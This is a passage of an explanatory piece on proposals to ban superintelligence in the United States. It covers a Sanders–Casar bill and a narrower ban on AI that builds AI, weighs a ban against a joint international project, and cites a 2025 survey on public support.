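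Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence in the United States. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause the development of advanced AI. Congress has not passed it. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which would prohibit what Mowshowitz describes as the core of Anthropic's business plan. Such a law would ease Anthropic's fear of losing to other American companies, but not its fear of losing to foreign ones.

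A ban would avoid some of the difficulties of a joint project. Countries wouldn't have to divide the future between them, and inspectors would only need to find forbidden systems, not determine their goals. But rivals would still have to comply, and enforcement might require intrusive surveillance. If the ban were temporary, they would also have to decide who could build the system afterward.

Americans seem closer to supporting a ban on superintelligence than a race to build it. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. A better design could persuade only those among the 64% who would accept superintelligence under the right conditions.
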